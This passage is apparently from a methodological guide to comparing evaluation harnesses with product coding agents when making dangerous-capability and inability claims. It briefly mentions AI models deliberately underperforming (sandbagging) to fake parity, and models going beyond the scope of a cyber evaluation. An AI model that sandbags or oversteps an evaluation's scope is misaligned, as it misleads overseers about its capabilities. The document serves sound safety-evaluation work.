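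The 45 hard tasks are a better check because Liu and Han chose them by difficulty rating, before any run. Claude Code passed 36, 37 and 36 of these tasks, and mini-SWE-agent passed 37. The product's lead on hard tasks didn't appear in these results, but with so few tasks, the 95% interval still includes a lead of up to 7.4 points.

A second, rougher comparison used DeepSeek's command-line harness. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the harness passed 21 of the 45 hard tasks in a single run, one fewer than mini-SWE-agent.

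### Harness swaps compared with reruns

Unlike most other studies, Liu and Han's measured harness swaps and reruns on the same scale. On the hard tasks, a rerun flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, as did a harness swap. A change of model flipped 26%. On the larger set, where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran twice in every harness, reruns flipped 6 to 8% of outcomes and harness swaps flipped 7 to 8%.

Changing the harness also made little difference to which source files the agents edited. For five of the models, the researchers compared the files edited in two attempts at the same task, using a score that is 1 when the sets of files are identical. Two runs of the same model scored 0.80 in the same harness and 0.79 in different harnesses, while two different models in the same harness scored 0.74. Most fixes touch only one file, which keeps all three scores high, but the researchers detected a difference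 only when the model changed.

They also looked for tasks that one harness reliably wins. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which the same pair of harnesses disagreed on a hard task in both runs. The same harness won both times in 5 of them, and the winner changed in the other 7, which is about what chance would produce.

These flip rates make reruns more useful in a cross-run. With 66 tasks, ten runs of each harness and both flip rates at 13%, an evaluator could detect a difference of about 3.9 points four times in five. If the rerun flip rate were only 10%, the difference would have to be 6.9 points to be detected as often.

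A flip rate can also miss a real harness effect, because it counts disagreements without regard to which harness won them. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, mini-SWE-agent passed 353 tasks and OpenCode passed 312. Harness swaps with Qwen models on that set flipped at most 16% of tasks, or about 71, which is close to the 13% that flipped in a rerun. But to finish 41 tasks behind, OpenCode must have lost at least about 79% of its disagreements with mini-SWE-agent (56 if there were 71).

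### Two exceptions, both involving OpenCode

With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 7.9 points lower than Claude Code and 9.2 points lower than mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han traced much of the gap to a limit of 32,000 tokens on a single reply. OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue after the limit cuts off a reply. In 34 runs the cut-off reply was the last step, and 33 of those runs failed, nearly all of them without any change to the code. Claude Code's limit cut off replies in 52 runs, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue, and only one run ended there. When Liu and Han excluded tasks on which either harness hit a limit or lost its run, OpenCode's deficits fell to 3.4 and 4.6 points.

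Raising the limit to 131,000 tokens on the 73 most affected tasks increased OpenCode's passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 (*p* = 0.076). The cut-offs also vary from run to run. OpenCode passed 59% of attempts when rerun, with nothing changed, on 41 tasks it had failed because of a cut-off. Each harness ran this model only once on the larger set, so the size of the deficit is less certain than its cause.

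The second exception favours OpenCode. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode passed 27 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. OpenCode's lead was 14 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. On the larger set, the two harnesses were 1.8 points apart with the same model. The hard-task result is one of 21 comparisons between two harnesses on those tasks, so it needs confirmation on other hard tasks.

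The reasoning setting can change how harnesses compare. When Liu and Han turned off thinking in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses. Harnesses that tie at one effort level may therefore differ at another.

### What the harnesses cost

The harnesses differed more in cost than in pass rate, though the cost difference also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much per attempt as OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second, with no detectable gain in pass rate. With Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

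The harness with the shortest prompt, mini-SWE-agent, used the most tokens because it took more steps and each step sends the growing history again. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code.

When harnesses differ in how many tokens they use, a low token limit can create a gap in their scores. Liu and Han rescored finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in three harnesses, counting any attempt that used more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. Without the limit, the harnesses had all scored about 83%, within 0.2 points of one another. With it, Claude Code scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. The agents had not worked under the limit and might have adapted to it, but an evaluator who saw only the limited scores would have attributed the 20-point gap to elicitation.

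Newer versions of a product don't necessarily elicit better performance from a model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), cited by Liu and Han, ran 35 consecutive releases of one harness with the same model and found no significant gain in score, while token use nearly doubled.

### Vendors' harnesses against a neutral one

Arjmandi asked whether models solve more tasks in a harness that their developer tuned for them than in a general one. He ran Claude Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's Agent SDK and GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's Codex SDK, which let programmers use those companies' harnesses. He also ran both models in deepagents, a general harness that works with many developers' models. Evaluators need this kind of harness, so the comparison is close to a cross-run.

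Of the 80 tasks, 61 were repairs to private codebases owned by Arjmandi's organisation, and 19 were contest problems published after the models' documented training cut-offs. Each harness attempted every task twice.

The vendor's harness scored 1.25 points lower than the neutral one with Opus 4.8 (95% interval −10.0 to 7.5) and 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5 (−4.4 to 6.9). These results don't establish parity, because the 90% intervals for both models extend to a vendor lead of about 6 points, and neither result would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin.

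The run conditions add to the uncertainty. With Opus 4.8, the neutral harness hit the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, while Anthropic's harness hit it once. Of those 32 runs, 21 had produced no passing patch. If all 21 had succeeded with more time, the neutral harness would have led by about 14 points. The Codex runs had half as much memory as the others, which may have hurt Codex's results.

The near-tie on Opus 4.8 also combines two opposite results. On the repairs, Anthropic's harness scored 37.7% and the neutral one 46.7%, a deficit of 9.0 points. On the contest problems it scored 84.2% against 60.5%, a lead of 23.7 points. Weighted by the number of tasks, these give the overall figure:

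(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.25 points

Arjmandi tested the split by repeatedly shuffling the labels "repair" and "contest" among the tasks. Shuffling produced a contrast as large as the real one with probability 0.003. But he chose this split over other possible ones after seeing the results for each group of tasks. The lead on contest tasks also rests on only 38 attempts per harness. Anthropic's harness passed 32 and the neutral one passed 23.

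Other evidence gives the repair result little support. With the newer Opus 5.5, Claude Code did slightly better than mini-SWE-agent on the larger set of repairs and about the same on the hard ones. The contest result could not be checked with GPT-5.5, which solved every contest problem in both harnesses. Still, an evaluator who saw only the −1.25 would have missed what may be a serious weakness of the neutral harness on short, self-contained problems.

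The vendors' harnesses were also cheaper in the recorded data. The neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus 4.8 and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. The order could be reversed for Opus 4.8, because 58 Anthropic runs have no usage records.

### Ramp's benchmark and stronger models

Ramp ran models on its own coding benchmark in their native harnesses and in a generic one whose only tool was bash. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) lists the three models whose scores fell most in the generic harness and the three whose scores fell least. The table's index is Artificial Analysis's general measure of model capability.

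| Model | Index | Native harness | Bash only | Native harness's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | 9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | 9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | 9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | −3.4 |

All twelve scores are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 attempts behind each. If reruns flip 13% of outcomes, a lead would have a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance alone. The three large leads are around six times that, so they are very unlikely to be noise. Testing GPT-6.1 Terra only with bash would have understated what it can do on these tasks by nearly 10 points. Opus 5.5 scored higher in the generic harness by about two standard errors, so the difference could still be luck.

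micjm argues that stronger models lose less in a generic harness. Across 13 models, the index accounts for about 30% of the variation in how much a model lost (*p* = 0.051). Even that borderline figure flatters the claim. The blogger noticed the pattern in Ramp's chart and then tested it on the same data, so the *p*-value does not have its usual meaning. Running the test only once, as micjm did, doesn't solve that problem.

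GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder also fit the claim badly. They are almost equally strong by the index, but one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. The developer may matter as much as strength. Two of the three models that lost most are OpenAI's, and both Claude models are among those that lost least. Models from one company share training methods, so the results for the 13 models are not fully independent.

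CAIS saw a similar divide on SWE-bench Pro, where Codex beat Terminus 2 by 4 to 15 points with three OpenAI models, while two Claude models in Terminus 2 matched or beat Anthropic's own figures. Training could be the cause, as OpenAI's models may have come to rely on tools that Codex provides but a bare command line lacks. Liu and Han cite a 2026 study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on one harness's runs lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

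METR found no advantage for Codex over Triframe with GPT-5, and Arjmandi found almost none over deepagents with GPT-5.5. A general harness can apparently get as much from OpenAI's models as Codex does, even if the barest ones can't. CAIS's results suggest that model strength matters within one developer's range, since GPT-5.4 mini and nano gained about three times as much from Codex as the full GPT-5.4 did. A strong Claude model probably loses little in a bare harness, but evaluators can't safely assume the same of a strong model from another developer.

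### Why some studies find much larger gaps

Several comparisons among products and open-source agents found far larger spreads. In Harness-Bench (Yao and colleagues, 2026), the scores of six harnesses running the same pool of models spanned 23.8 points. In Claw-SWE-Bench, the scores of five harnesses running one model spanned 27.4 points. Other spreads are small. In Agents' Last Exam, according to Liu and Han, the scores of five harnesses running one model spanned 4.9 points, while those of twelve models in one harness spanned 16.8 points.

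Some differences between harnesses are no larger than chance would produce. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* compares 12 harness configurations on Kimi K3, a model that most of the harnesses' makers did not build for. Codex came first with 66.7%, and two others tied for last with 50.0%. Kimi Code, which shares the model's name, scored 56.7%. Each configuration had only 30 attempts. If 13% of results flipped on a rerun, each score would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, and the best and worst of 12 equally good harnesses would be about 15 points apart on average. The observed gap was 16.7 points.

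Chance can't explain the gap between harnesses' scores on Harness-Bench. By Arjmandi's account, the benchmark has 106 tasks and 5,194 runs, which is 49 passes through the tasks, or about eight for each harness. With that much data, six equally good harnesses should score only about 2 points apart if their outcomes flip at the same rate. The harnesses, or the way the researchers set them up, made a large difference. Yao and colleagues present the scores as diagnostics of particular configurations. The benchmark covers a wider range of agent workflows than code repair, so harnesses built for programming may also have been used for tasks they weren't designed for.

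The connection between harness and benchmark is a likely explanation for the large gaps in *Claw-SWE-Bench*. Changing only OpenClaw's adapter moved its score by more than 50 points, about twice the spread among all five harnesses. Liu and Han took more care to test their harnesses under equal conditions. For example, they preinstalled a search program that OpenCode normally downloads when it first runs, because it could not have downloaded it offline. This care may partly explain why their gaps were smaller.

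Model strength probably also contributes. On Liu and Han's larger set, the best and worst harnesses were about 5 and 9 points apart with the two Qwen models, but only about 2 points apart with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 passes so many of these tasks that there was little room for a gap. Model strength can't be the whole explanation, because the 14-point gap on the hard tasks was with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

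Researchers can also shrink the gap between harnesses' results by making the harnesses more alike. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source agents, OpenCode, Goose and OpenHands. They gave all three agents largely the same system prompt and the same written procedures for jobs such as debugging, which removed part of what a harness comparison should measure.

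With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the three agents scored 48 to 50%. With MiniMax M2.5, Goose scored 38% and the other two scored 46%. The 95% interval for that 8-point gap just reaches zero. The study's breakdown of outcomes doesn't quite match these percentages. It lists 17 solved tasks for Goose with MiniMax M2.5, but 38% of 50 would be 19. The study used single runs on 50 tasks, so it could easily have missed a difference that would matter to a safety decision.

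Vats and Golev's headline result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but the count for Goose looks wrong. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's total is about 750 tokens per turn. That is less than the fixed instructions alone in mini-SWE-agent, the smallest that Liu and Han measured, and Goose's total would also have to cover the task and the history. Goose reports only a total, which may leave out the text it resends at every turn. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible contributor to the gap.

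Their records of how runs failed are more useful. OpenHands ended 6 runs with Qwen 3.6 Plus and 8 with MiniMax M2.5 by accepting a plausible but wrong solution, which Goose and OpenCode never did. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands matched OpenCode's pass rate with both models, so an evaluator who looked only at the scores would have missed that the two agents fail in different ways.

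## Finding the cause of a gap and stating what the result supports

When the product outscores the harness by more than chance would explain, the evaluator has to find out why, because the cause may also have lowered the dangerous-capability score. The evaluator should first read the transcripts from tasks that only the product passed.

Many of those tasks will differ only by chance. In the 500-task example, the product alone passed 40 tasks and the evaluation harness alone passed 24. If the 24 were all luck, luck probably also explains about 24 of the 40, and only about 16 reflect a real advantage. Rerunning both harnesses a few times on the 40 tasks shows which ones the product keeps passing and the evaluation harness keeps failing. The transcripts from those tasks are the most informative.

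### Ruling out technical faults

A comparison on exploit tasks illustrates what can and can't be learned from transcripts. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) compares Claude Code and OpenCode, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on writing working exploits for flaws in the kernel, the core of an operating system. Both had the same prompt, supplied tools and call limit. In 70 matched attempts, Claude Code solved 31 and OpenCode solved 20. Claude Code alone solved 17 and OpenCode alone 6 (*p* = 0.035).

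Ten of the 17 tasks were Linux tasks that came with code to trigger the flaw. On those ten, OpenCode made more tool calls and ran more programs than Claude Code, but it reached the final checker on only five and hit its call limit on six. The researchers interpret this as a difference in how well the two harnesses coordinate analysing, running and checking. The call limit itself could also have caused OpenCode to fail some of the tasks. Rerunning the six with a higher limit would help distinguish these explanations, and would take much less work than redesigning a harness.

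Other faults to look for are cut-off replies, missing tools, correct answers that the grader rejected, and blocked trials. A fault's effect can be unclear. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode without its search program passed five fewer of the 45 hard tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but one or two more with two other models. An evaluator should still repair such a fault, but not assume that it caused the gap.

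The product's passes need checking too, in case a leak helped only the product. In the web-enabled runs that Liu and Han discarded, the DeepSeek and Qwen models passed 96% of the attempts in which they fetched the published fix and 71% of those in which they never used the network. The Claude models fetched a fix in only 4 of 445 attempts.

### Testing a fix against an unmodified rerun

Liu and Han's attempt to repair OpenCode shows why a fix needs its own control. They added to OpenCode the message that Claude Code uses to make a model continue, then reran the 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed with Qwen3.8-27B, mostly because replies were cut off. The modified harness passed 63% of its attempts on tasks where the first run had scored zero, which looks like a successful repair.

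But the unmodified harness, rerun on the same tasks, passed 59%. Six tasks improved with the new message, two got worse and 33 tied (*p* = 0.29). Most of the apparent recovery came from choosing tasks that had failed once and trying them again. The message was sent in only 15% of the new attempts, because most runs no longer hit the limit.

An evaluator who suspects a particular component should therefore run the old and new versions of the harness side by side. This comparison needs as many tasks as the cross-run, and often more attempts. If one component accounts for half of a 6-point gap, the test has to detect a 3-point difference. With 445 tasks and the flip rates assumed earlier, that takes about five runs of each version.

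### What component tests have found

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a package of changes to one harness. The original version kept the full history and stopped when the context window was full. The modified version shortened old tool results as the window filled, kept the newest four in full, and prompted the model to try something else when it repeated a failing command. It also corrected a few predictable command errors. Both versions ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks at three window sizes.

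| Context window (tokens) | Solved by original | Solved by modified version | McNemar's exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | < 0.0001 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 0.06 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 1.00 |

The package raised the number of solved tasks by two-thirds in the smallest window and made no difference in the largest. In the smallest window, the modified version took about twice as many turns in total, because it could keep working after the original had run out of room. The package also helped three other models in the smallest window. Lewis ran each version once per task and did not test the changes separately, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from shortening the history.

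These results support the concern that short tasks can hide poor history handling. A component test should therefore fill about as much of the context window as the dangerous tasks do.

Removing parts of a product can be just as misleading. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on the 45 hard tasks and passed 36, 35 and 35 in three ordinary runs. Without the file-editing tools, it passed 36 and 37. Without the shell, it passed 34. With so few tasks, a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed, but a simpler explanation is that a model without its editing tools can edit through the shell, and one without the shell can still read and edit files. Two components can each seem unnecessary because the other does the same job. Adding a product's component to the evaluation harness is usually more informative than removing it from the product, because it tests a repair the evaluator might make.

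The right repair also depends on the model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan et al., 2026) varied three harness components across four models and two benchmarks. Predefined tools helped models that were weak at using bash, but models that used bash well did better with bash alone. Planning raised the success rates of weaker models and slightly lowered those of stronger ones. An evaluator who copies every feature of Claude Code into a general harness could therefore make it worse for some models.

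### Models trained for one harness

Sometimes a model scores lower in an evaluation harness because it was fine-tuned on transcripts from a different one, not because the harness is faulty. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested open models that others had fine-tuned on transcripts from particular harnesses. Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, trained on OpenHands transcripts, scored 49.7% in OpenHands and 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent.

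That figure needs some care because the 49.7% is a published score, while the researchers measured the 20.4% themselves. They also ran the model in Claude Code and got 46.0%, which leaves a 26-point gap between two of their own runs. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the differences to fine-tuning because the base models' scores varied by fewer points. But the base models started from lower scores, and Qwen3-32B lost proportionally more than Nebius's model, falling from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent. Fine-tuning probably made models more dependent on one harness, but some of the drop may reflect how little mini-SWE-agent helps a weak model.

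SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B's score dropped to 8.4% in OpenCode, below that of its untrained base model, because OpenCode could not parse the format of the model's tool calls. An evaluator could mistake the low score for a lack of ability, but most of the transcripts contain no action that OpenCode could carry out.

Commercial developers train for their products' features too. OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained natively to work across several context windows through compaction. But METR's preliminary tests found no benefit from running it in Codex or in a simple harness that compacted the model's history. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues speculate that Anthropic gains by training Claude inside Claude Code and adjusting the product to suit the model, but they say their data can't establish this.

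*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) separates the best result any model could get in a harness from how far the current model falls short of it, which a harness comparison mixes together. In one experiment with small web-browsing tasks, a new harness let the model batch its clicks. Without further training, the model did worse because it used this option badly. After further training in the new harness, it beat a model trained further in the old one.

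This matters most for models with public weights. Someone who wants to misuse such a model can train it for whatever harness they like, so a tie between two harnesses is weak evidence of what the model could do after that training.

### Choosing a remedy

Repairing the evaluation harness is the natural first choice, and it often works. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) improved a simple loop so that it carried out what the model intended and reported the results accurately. The paper adapted the loop's tools to each model family but did no tuning for specific tasks. Across four coding benchmarks, this harness matched or beat the developers' reported scores, within confidence intervals, in 61 of 66 cases.

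After repairing the harness, the evaluator should repeat the cross-run on tasks not used in the diagnosis, because the repair may have improved performance only on the tasks used to make it. The evaluator should then rerun the dangerous-capability evaluation.

A more direct remedy is to run the dangerous tasks in the product's harness with unfiltered access. This measures the product's score on the tasks that matter, without assuming that a result on harmless code carries over. The main obstacle for outsiders is getting that access. *Claw-Eval* (2026) also objects that product harnesses change between releases, so nobody can reproduce the old scores. Storing the exact program file partly solves this, but not if the product depends on services that the developer later changes.

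Dangerous runs also need strong containment, whichever harness the evaluator uses. OpenAI reported that models went beyond the scope of a UK AISI cyber evaluation that began in July 2026. UK AISI identified 19 such events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

Evaluators can also use several harnesses and report the best result, which Gundlach and colleagues recommend for measuring maximum capability. The gain may be modest when the harnesses are already good. In a version of *Harness-Bench* (2026) with 274 general tasks, using training tasks to choose a harness for each model raised the share of held-out tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points over using one harness for every model.

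The "best" harness must be the one that performs best overall, chosen on separate tasks as METR does. Taking the best result on each task inflates the score because it favors lucky runs. METR calculated a time horizon for an imaginary agent that matched the best-performing agent on every task, and got about 10 hours, nearly four times its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warned that this figure was biased upward, but it could still serve as a cautious estimate in an argument that a model lacks a capability, where overestimating the model is the safer mistake.

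### Adding an allowance

The cheapest remedy is to leave the evaluation as it is and add the product's possible lead to the score. Suppose a model scores 40% on a dangerous-capability evaluation whose threshold is 50%. In the 500-task example, the product's lead was at most 5.8 points, the upper end of the 90% interval. The adjusted score is

40 + 5.8 = 45.8%

This is below the threshold, but the calculation treats the 40% as exact. If it comes from 100 tasks that stand for a wider range of dangerous work, its standard error is about 4.9 points. The cross-run's estimate of the lead was 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Combining the two gives an upper end of

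40 + 3.2 + 1.645 × √(4.9² + 1.6²) ≈ 51.7%

The model could therefore be over the threshold even if the lead carries over perfectly.

The size of the lead may also depend on how hard the tasks are. In the example, the evaluation harness passed 80% of the harmless tasks, so a 5.8-point lead would put the product at 85.8%. That raises the odds (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) from 4 to about 6, a factor of 1.51. Adding 5.8 points to a score of 40% gives 45.8%, while multiplying its odds by 1.51 gives 50.2%, just over the threshold. The evaluator can't tell from the cross-run which calculation to use.

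Neither is likely to carry over exactly. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that the highest-scoring harness changed from one collection of tasks to another for four of the five models tested. Claude Code's lead over OpenCode also varied, from 1.8 points with Opus 5.5 on Liu and Han's larger set of software repairs, where the upper end of the interval was 3.5, to 15.7 points with Sonnet 4.6 on the kernel exploits. The models differ, so the tasks may not explain all of the change, but an allowance of 3.5 points would have been far too small for the exploits.

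An allowance is therefore reasonable only when the score is far below the threshold. If a model scores 8% against a threshold of 50%, the decision would be the same even if the allowance were several times too small. If it scores 40%, the evaluator should repair the harness or run at least some of the dangerous tasks in both the harness and the product agent.

### Cross-runs in safety reports

Few safety reports so far appear to compare a product with an evaluation harness on dangerous tasks. The clearest example is the kernel study, but its other harness was an open-source coding agent, not one that a safety evaluator had built. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) uses hacking challenges to compare Claude Code and Codex with harnesses made for security work. *ResearchGym* (2026) compares Claude Code with Codex on AI research, but Claude Code ran Opus 4.5 and Codex ran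 GPT-5.2-Codex, so the results can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

Irregular, an outside security company, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real systems. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives the success rate of the strongest harness, which is the right number for arguing that a model can't do a task. If Irregular also published the weaker harnesses' scores, readers could see how much the choice of harness affected the result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* later reported 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges solved, compared with 34 for Sol. Readers can attribute that rise to the model only if they know that Astra didn't also have a better harness.

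METR reported no comparison with Codex for Sol, though it had much of what it needed to run one without filters. OpenAI had given it the setup guide and a "railfree" version of the model, apparently one without the usual guardrails.

Some documents describe the limits of a harness without measuring their effect. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta, notes that many real cyber tasks depend on combining varied tools with memory, planning and retrieval. Readers can infer which way the score may be wrong, but not by how much.

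Comparisons between models also depend on the harness. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities. A harness that suited Mythos 5 better would exaggerate that difference, much as Opus 4.5 wrongly ranked below the older Opus 4.1 when tested with CORE-Agent.

### The conclusion each result permits

The table assumes a margin of 5 points, fixed before the runs. Each sentence is about as strong as the result allows.

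| Result | Example of a 90% interval for the product's lead | Sentence it permits in an inability argument |
|---|---|---|
| Product ahead | 0.6 to 5.8 points | "The evaluation harness underestimated the model on these tasks, so its low score on dangerous tasks is not enough to show inability." |
| Parity within the margin | −2.2 to 3.0 points | "On these tasks, the product's lead over the evaluation harness is probably less than 5 points." |
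| Inconclusive | −4.4 to 13.3 points | "The comparison could not rule out an important product lead and does not support the claim of strong elicitation." |
| Evaluation harness ahead | −5.8 to −0.6 points | "The evaluation harness got more out of the model than the product did on these tasks, and its score is still a lower bound." |

If the product is clearly ahead but within the margin, the parity sentence still holds, but the report should add that the product did better. If filters blocked some of the product's trials, the last three sentences apply only to the tasks that ran unblocked in both harnesses.

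None of the four sentences means that the model lacks a dangerous capability. To infer that from parity, evaluators also need evidence that the tasks resemble the dangerous activity and that the model was trying. A model that deliberately underperformed, or whose developer had suppressed the relevant skills, could score equally badly in both harnesses, so the cross-run would show parity.

METR dealt with this partly by asking the developer. For the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, besides the assurance that nobody had suppressed the relevant capabilities, OpenAI told METR that

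- OpenAI had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results
- the measured capabilities fitted the trend expected from the increase in training compute.

These assurances cover the developer's unreleased tools, which a cross-run can't test because only the developer knows about them. They are weaker than a measurement, though, because METR did not verify them and the word "drastically" does not rule out a technique that adds several points, which could be enough to cross a threshold. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

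### What to disclose about the comparison

Besides the settings for each half of the cross-run, a reader who has to judge an inability argument needs to know:

- how the evaluator chose the tasks, and how they differ from the dangerous ones
- the margin, the reason for it, and when the evaluator fixed it
- how many tasks passed only in the product and how many only in the evaluation harness, with the interval for the difference
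- how many tasks flipped when each harness was rerun unchanged
- the number of blocked trials in each harness, and the rule for scoring them
- which transcripts the evaluator read, and every rescored run
- any repair made after seeing the results, with the scores before and after it
- every harness tried, including those that did worse
- whether any dangerous tasks ran in both harnesses, and with which version of the model
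- the size of any allowance, and the evidence that it carries over to the dangerous tasks
- what the developer assured the evaluator, what the evaluator verified, and who could block or edit the report.
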